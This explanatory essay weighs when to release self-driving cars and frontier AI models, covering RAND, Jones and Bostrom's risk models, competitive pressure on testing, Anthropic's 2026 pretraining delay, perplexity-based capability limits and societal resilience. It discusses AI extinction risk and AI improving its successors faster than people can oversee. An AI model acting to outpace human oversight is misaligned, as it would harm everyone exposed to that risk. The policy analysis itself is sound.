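*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, made the best-known calculation in favour of early release. It compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The comparison was run under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

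About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. In a simplified example, self-driving cars that did a fifth of the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers would save 800 lives a year. At 90% safer, they would save 7,200. Allowing the 10% safer cars ten years early would save 8,000 lives directly. If the experience also brought the 90% level forward by two years, it would save another 12,800, so more than half of the benefit would come from learning.

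But early crashes could also turn the public against the cars. If that delayed the 90% level by two years, early release would lead to 12,800 deaths and prevent 8,000. Something like this happened to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

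Crash data since then suggest that self-driving cars can be much safer than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human driving. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had less than one fatal crash over that distance, so the study can't show how many deaths the cars prevent. It is also poor evidence for releasing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, because Waymo tested its cars for more than a decade before opening a fully driverless service to the public.

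RAND's result depends on crashes being small and mostly separate, so that engineers can learn from each one. Suppose 100,000 cars each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing on a given day. If the crashes are independent, there will be about one a day. If all the cars share a software fault that strikes on one day in 100,000, the average is still one a day, but all the crashes happen at once, before engineers can learn from the first. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so AI failures may be more like the crashes caused by a shared fault, especially if an attacker finds a trick that works on every copy.

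### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year that people use it. Society decides how many years to use AI before stopping for good.

One more year of AI is worth having if the extra consumption is worth more than the added risk to everyone's lives. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should continue as long as

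v < growth rate / yearly risk

With Jones's numbers, the right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10. Jones puts v at about 6 today, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and another purchase means less to them. Society should stop using it when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always does them the same amount of good. At higher values, the good that consumption can do has an upper limit.

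| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Economists use all three values, so the model's answer can range from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to hardly using AI at all. The answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 2%, the right-hand side would be 5, which is already below today's v, so society should never start using AI. But Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because they are then trading one risk of death against another.

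Jones's simple model can't account for testing, because it assumes that nothing people do changes the yearly risk. Adding safety research to the model can raise the total chance of extinction, because people would use the safer technology for longer. If research halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, and γ were 2, society should use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total chance of extinction would rise slightly, from 4.4% to 5.3%.

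In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones used a model in which spending could lower the risk. Under most of his assumptions, it was worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to do so.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who helped start the modern debate about AI risk, compares developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ageing, which kills most people and which superintelligence might cure.

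The calculation is "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only what happens to people who already exist. Suppose they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, since they would no longer grow old. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, developing it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any probability of catastrophe p below about 97%. Bostrom does not present a risk that high as acceptable. His more detailed calculations allow for the speed of safety research and the possibility that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

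The best time to release a system depends on how fast the risk falls. About 0.7% of the people alive today will die in the next year. If the risk of catastrophe is now 20%, waiting a year benefits existing people only if the risk falls by at least about 0.6 percentage points, because a smaller drop would not make up for the deaths during the wait.

Safety research may progress faster once engineers have the system to study. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to human-level AI, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A pause for safety can thus be justified even in a calculation where enormous risks are acceptable. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

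Bostrom's answer would change if he counted future generations. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, so even a slight reduction in its likelihood could outweigh the deaths that occur during a delay. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left this perspective out because of length and that it matters for an overall judgement.

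In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic thought the paper assumed away almost all of the moral and practical problems, and expected people to use it to support a vague sense that faster is better. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it was worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies. That is a good defence of the paper as philosophy, but the paper is a weak basis for releasing a model because a government also has to consider children who haven't been born yet and people who never agreed to take the risk.

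In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the acceptable level of risk also depends on whose interests count. Its author was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people should accept even more risk, because they have only their own remaining years to lose. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to deploy a system sooner, which could cancel out some of the gain in safety.

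The values of p in all these models are guesses. RAND could at least draw on decades of crash statistics, but nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from repeated observations.

### Why competitors cut testing short

All three calculations assume that one decision-maker controls the timing. In practice, a company that waits may simply hand its customers to a rival.

Suppose two companies can each test a new model for two months or for two weeks. If both take two months, each gains 10 (in invented units). If only one takes two weeks, it gains 14 and the other gains 4. If both take two weeks, each gains 7, because accidents become more likely. Each company does better with two weeks whatever the other does, so both choose two weeks and gain less than if both had taken two months.

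There is some evidence of this pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers who once had months with a model now had days. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter testing isn't always worse, since automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight, but it leaves people less time to notice something they weren't looking for.

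In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

A rival's careless release can also make safeguards less worthwhile, which is why OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause that lets the company relax them. In the rule, the rival's release reduces Δp. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would normally cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.2%. If attackers can use the rival's unprotected model instead, the same safeguards might cut it only from 1.1% to 1%. They would cost the same but prevent an eighth as much harm.

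OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so no company following the same rule could use it to become less careful than the least careful developer. But that developer's safeguards would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

### What Anthropic's six weeks bought

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

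Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost much. But the company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and the price may have risen for other reasons.

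The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

This estimate weakens the case against the delay as well as the case for it. If a six-week pause in pretraining barely delays dangerous abilities, it probably barely delays cures either. Anthropic mainly gains time for safety work. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than eleven years of one person's work, which could be valuable even if frontier AI advances at nearly the same speed.

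Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent AI from improving its successors faster than people can follow. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimates with the AI Futures Project's model.

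| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waits add up across successive models, but the total stays small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

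Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, far more than these measures would provide. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China.

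Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, pushing its rivals to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this works well only if the company stays near the front, which also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that companies should regulate themselves.

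### Limits that every company shares

If a limit applied to all the leading developers, no company would lose customers to another by waiting, and the wait would delay dangerous abilities at all of them instead of at just one. The public would still have to wait for the benefits.

According to C-Level Folha's *Cientista da OpenAI propõe limitar uso de IA no setor* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers promise not to exceed a set level of capability until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman supported the idea.

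Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. Since lower perplexity means better prediction, the limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't require anyone to agree on a list of dangerous tasks. But it is a poor measure of skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning or from new tools. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), adding that companies could easily game the measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Using other measurements alongside perplexity, which the proposal mentions,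 could fix part of this. Someone would still have to check that companies were reporting honestly, and the limits wouldn't restrain developers who refused to join.

### Making society harder to harm

Limits and delays are both attempts to control what AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for more attention to what happens after a capability exists. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

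Resilience lowers L, the possible loss. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup loses less in an attack, and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA make it harder to turn a recipe into a pathogen. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including a rival's or one that anyone can download. If they halved the possible loss in the earlier example to $250 billion, a six-week delay would have to cut the risk by 0.6 points instead of 0.3 to be worthwhile. Resilience therefore weakens the case for delay, although a delay can provide time to build it.

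Kapoor and colleagues reject two extremes. The first is the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and transform society by itself. They attribute this view to many AI executives and to some of the industry's harshest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The second is to treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit the technology around them. For example, people who believe AI will soon cure nearly every disease tend to ignore how long clinical trials take, while their opponents treat the length of trials as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

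Their position depends partly on a forecast. In their evaluations, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. If AI learned to do such research well, its abilities might improve faster than institutions could adapt. AI has already advanced very quickly in mathematics, but a proof is much easier to check than a new research direction.

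Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience. Judging by Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws, money alone may not make the work quick. Resilience also can't reduce a loss that nobody survives, so it offers little protection against the extinction risks that Jones and Bostrom tried to weigh.
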